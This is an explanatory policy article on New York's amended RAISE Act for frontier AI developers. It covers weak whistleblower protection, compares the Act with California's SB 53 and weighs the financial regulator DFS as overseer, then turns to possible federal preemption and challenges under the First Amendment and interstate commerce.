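Employees may be the best source of evidence about a skipped test, but the Amended Act doesn't protect them. The law firm Jones Walker wrote that the statute prohibited retaliation against employees who reported dangerous activity, but the sponsors had dropped that clause before the June 2025 vote.

Employees in New York still have some protection under section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which bars retaliation against workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An engineer who told the attorney general that her employer had ignored its framework would probably be protected, because ignoring a framework violates the Act.

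Unlike SB 53, section 740 doesn't require companies to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee with a vague but serious worry might use such a channel long before she had enough evidence to approach the state.

In September, James issued an alert inviting technology workers to send her office information about dangerous and potentially illegal AI development. The alert gives employees a place to report, but no additional legal rights if their employer finds out they did so.

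### Comparison with California

SB 53 relies on an existing emergency agency and creates no new regulator.

| | SB 53 | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, within DFS |
| Registration and fees | None | Both, for large developers |
| Power to make rules | Only to recognize federal reporting standards | To implement the Act and consider more disclosure |
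| Who can seek fines | Attorney general | Attorney general, and DIGIT for registration and fees |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| First annual report on incidents | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | In the act | Only under general labour law |

New York's main advantage is that it has a permanent staff whose job includes AI and whose costs the industry covers.

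### Is a financial regulator the right choice?

DFS has relevant experience running filing systems, handling confidential documents and charging the companies it supervises for its costs. Its cybersecurity rules require banks and insurers to report certain attacks within 72 hours, so its staff are used to initial reports written in a hurry. When Hochul signed the bill, the department's acting superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, also pointed to its work on how financial companies use AI.

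The Department of Financial Services (DFS) supervises banks that use AI, but that is different from judging whether a new model could help someone make a virus. Most of the harms in the Act have nothing to do with finance. If a developer reports that its model has helped with a chemical attack, DFS can't send doctors or police and will have to alert agencies that can. California's Office of Emergency Services is better placed to respond to a disaster, though coordinating a response doesn't require AI expertise either. New York has tried to reduce the problem by involving its Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services in implementing the Act.

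The Act requires developers to cover the Office's operating costs through a fee, which can protect the Office from budget cuts. Only a handful of companies pay the fee, so each could have a strong interest in keeping the Office small, but the Act doesn't let them set its budget, which should limit their influence.

DFS is a reasonable choice for the Office's current job because that job is mostly collecting filings, keeping them secure and noticing when one is late. It would be a weaker choice if the legislature passed Gounardes's bill on minimum standards, because the Office would then have to decide what makes a good test for biological danger. For that, it would need its own scientists or a much closer relationship with the Binghamton centre.

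### The federal threat

On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the original bill, President Trump issued the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and announces an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with that policy. It also directs the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considers onerous, including any that might unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information.

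An executive order can't repeal a state law. The RAISE Act's duties would end only if Congress passed a law overriding them, a valid federal regulation displaced them, or a court found them unconstitutional. On the day of the signing, Bores said New York had defeated Trump's attempt to stop the act through executive action. That was premature, since the task force could still sue once the law was in place.

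The federal government could argue that the Act burdens trade between the states, because a developer in California would have to report incidents that happen anywhere in the world by New York's deadlines. New York could answer that the Act covers only models with a connection to the state. The federal government could also claim that the Act violates the First Amendment by forcing companies to publish opinions about disputed dangers. This argument seems strongest against the framework, in which a company must explain how it judges catastrophic risk, and weaker against a report giving a model's release date and languages. If a court struck down one part of the Act, a severability clause would keep the rest in force.

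No one seems to have filed such a lawsuit against the RAISE Act by early December 2026, and Congress has not overridden the Act. In late November, Crowell & Moring still expected it to take effect on 1 January. But the White House hasn't changed its position. In September, an official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation.

The November elections have made the outcome harder to predict. Diario Libre expects the Democrats' victory to bring closer scrutiny of AI, and Crowell & Moring notes that the new majorities have promised federal legislation. Such a law could set minimum requirements and let states go further, or replace state rules altogether, and Trump could veto either version.

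If a court struck down only New York's Act, large developers would still have to publish frameworks under SB 53, but they would no longer have to report incidents within 72 hours, and New York would lose its registration system. If Congress overrode every state law on frontier models without imposing its own requirements, the frameworks would become voluntary again.
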